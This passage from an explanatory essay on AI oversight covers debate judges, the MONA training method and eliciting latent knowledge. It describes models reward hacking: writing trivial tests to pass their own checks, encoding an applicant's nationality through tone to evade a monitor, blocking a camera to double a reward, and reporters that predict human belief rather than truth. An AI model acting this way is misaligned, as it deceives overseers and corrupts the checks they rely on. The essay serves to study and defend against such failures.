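AI judges matter because people can't judge millions of debates, but their results are mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not significantly, and the small Gemma model fell to about chance. A judge that starts out 85% correct has far more right answers than wrong ones, so a debate that is equally likely to change either will lower its accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

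Even a knowledgeable debater may win for the wrong reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side exploited a cognitive bias, for example by being verbose. They chose that side in 121 of 196 judgements, or 62%. Judges alluded to the bias in only 13 of 194 written explanations, and those who did chose the side exploiting it about as often as everyone else. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies in the arguments chose that side in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to support a training programme for judges.

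Unlike these debaters, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) learned from the judge's decisions, which is the harder case. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human judge. One player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and the judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, the results were the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to hack the judge. Debate seems to make the judge harder to exploit, but not hard enough that optimising against it is safe.

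Debate's advantage may also shrink as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four games where a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### Approving each step before its outcome

A system that acts over many steps can earn approval through a plan that its judges don't recognise, even when a critic helps them. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a way to stop training from rewarding such plans without having to detect them.

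Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

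The researchers tried this in three environments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and that the program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training adds the rewards for the two steps, so trivial tests lead to a total of 1.1 and thorough tests to 0.7. MONA rewards the test-writing step with 0.1 in either case, so the model has no reason to make its own tests easy.

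The real training runs showed the same pattern. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high reward, yet its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, with the same graders, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had to prompt the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

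In the loan environment, the model rewrote applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote of an otherwise identical English teacher that "this extremely low margin needs careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's score fell sharply, confirming that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA showed no such drop, and its score was about as high as possible without using nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded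 mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still avoided mentioning it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so the monitor probably didn't cause the concealment.

The third environment was a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes for a double reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, agents needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy forecasts, agents performed well at some horizons without the hack.

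MONA's drawback is that an agent won't learn a good plan that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have expected little value from it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

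The theory sets some bounds on this loss. With perfect forecasts, MONA finds the best policy. If the forecasts describe how well an expert would do from each position, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. The experiments don't show how large the loss is in general, because the rewards MONA gave up in them came from unwanted hacks. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring would be enough.

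MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A model can still flatter the overseer, write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, or make a useless action sound promising. Developers can choose shorter steps that are easier to evaluate, but the agent still has an incentive to influence every forecast the overseer makes.

### When outcomes help and when they mislead

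Hindsight training gives the judge more information about outcomes, while MONA keeps outcomes from influencing the overseer's approval. The two methods address different failures.

| Behaviour | Rating after the outcome | Forecast before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely confirming a booking | Low, if the judge learns that there is no table | High, if the overseer believes the message |
| Writing trivial tests and passing them | High, if the judge sees only the passes | No higher than for thorough tests |
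| Making a brilliant move that nobody understands | High, once it has worked | Low |

Showing the judge the outcome corrects the impression that the assistant created about the false booking. But it strengthens the deception in the case of the trivial tests, because the agent created the apparent outcome as well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when outcomes influence the approval. For the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result that a frozen model obtained from the rewritten application. The agent went back to conveying nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to tone too. The simulation correctly found that summaries written this way led to profitable decisions, but no overseer had agreed to decisions made on that basis.

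Asking a smarter forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer set up a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and bid the price up without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding it.

The choice between the methods depends on whether the system could have interfered with the evidence about the outcome. A booking assistant normally can't alter the restaurant's own list of reservations, so showing the judge that list helps. An agent that wrote its own tests has already shaped the evidence, so a forecast is safer there. Research on both methods used narrow tasks and small or older models, and the MONA experiments with language models lasted only two steps. The experiments don't show how either method would work on a project that takes an agent days.

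### Asking the model what it knows

Everitt and colleagues suggested basing an agent's reward on its own beliefs, which requires finding out what the agent believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what a camera will show. Some futures look excellent on camera but are catastrophic, and the model may have inferred that someone tampered with the camera even though the video it predicts doesn't show the tampering.

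Such knowledge can arise as a by-product of training. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an announcement of a talk by Christiano, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. The model has no built-in way to report those velocities.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions in plain language. People would supply the training answers. For the robot hand, the question might be whether the hand is holding the ball.

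Suppose people label 1,000 clips and get 20 wrong because the hand in those clips only covers the ball. An honest reporter, which gives answers based on the model's own information, will match 980 labels, while one that predicts what a person watching the clip would believe will match all 1,000, so training favours the second. Suppose the developers then pay for careful checks and correct the 20 labels. The honest reporter will now match every label, but so will one that predicts what a careful checker would believe. These two will disagree only about clips that would fool a careful checker, which are the ones where the developers need the reporter most.

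Better labels therefore shift the problem to harder cases without removing it. Training could produce a reporter that states facts the model has already computed or one that predicts what people believe, and the result may depend on which is easier to learn. Stating those facts might be simple, but predicting people's beliefs may be just as simple for a model that has learned from human writing. Comparing the reporter's answers with people's answers can't show which kind training produced, since people can't label the cases where the two differ.

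Researchers can study a smaller version of the problem by building cases in which they know the truth and the detector doesn't. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) does this for measurement tampering, in which a system makes measurements indicate a success that hasn't occurred. A detector has to tell real successes from faked ones when the measurements look good for both. The paper recommends testing methods that read model internals on such cases. It leaves training a policy for later work, so a good result on the benchmark wouldn't show that a detector can withstand a system learning to get past it.

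Reading a model's knowledge might have helped in the simulated shop, where the assistant often misreported facts it apparently knew. In his talk, Christiano concentrates on cases like this, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. He argues that solving them would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

Wen and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried a probe on their RLHF-trained models. It did little better than guessing. The models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, in which case no reporter could have extracted the truth from them, or they may have done so and the probe missed it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

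A working reporter would be safer as an alarm than as a source of reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. If developers rewarded a policy whenever the reporter classified its claims as honest, training would favour honest claims and, equally, any internal activity that the reporter misclassified as honest.
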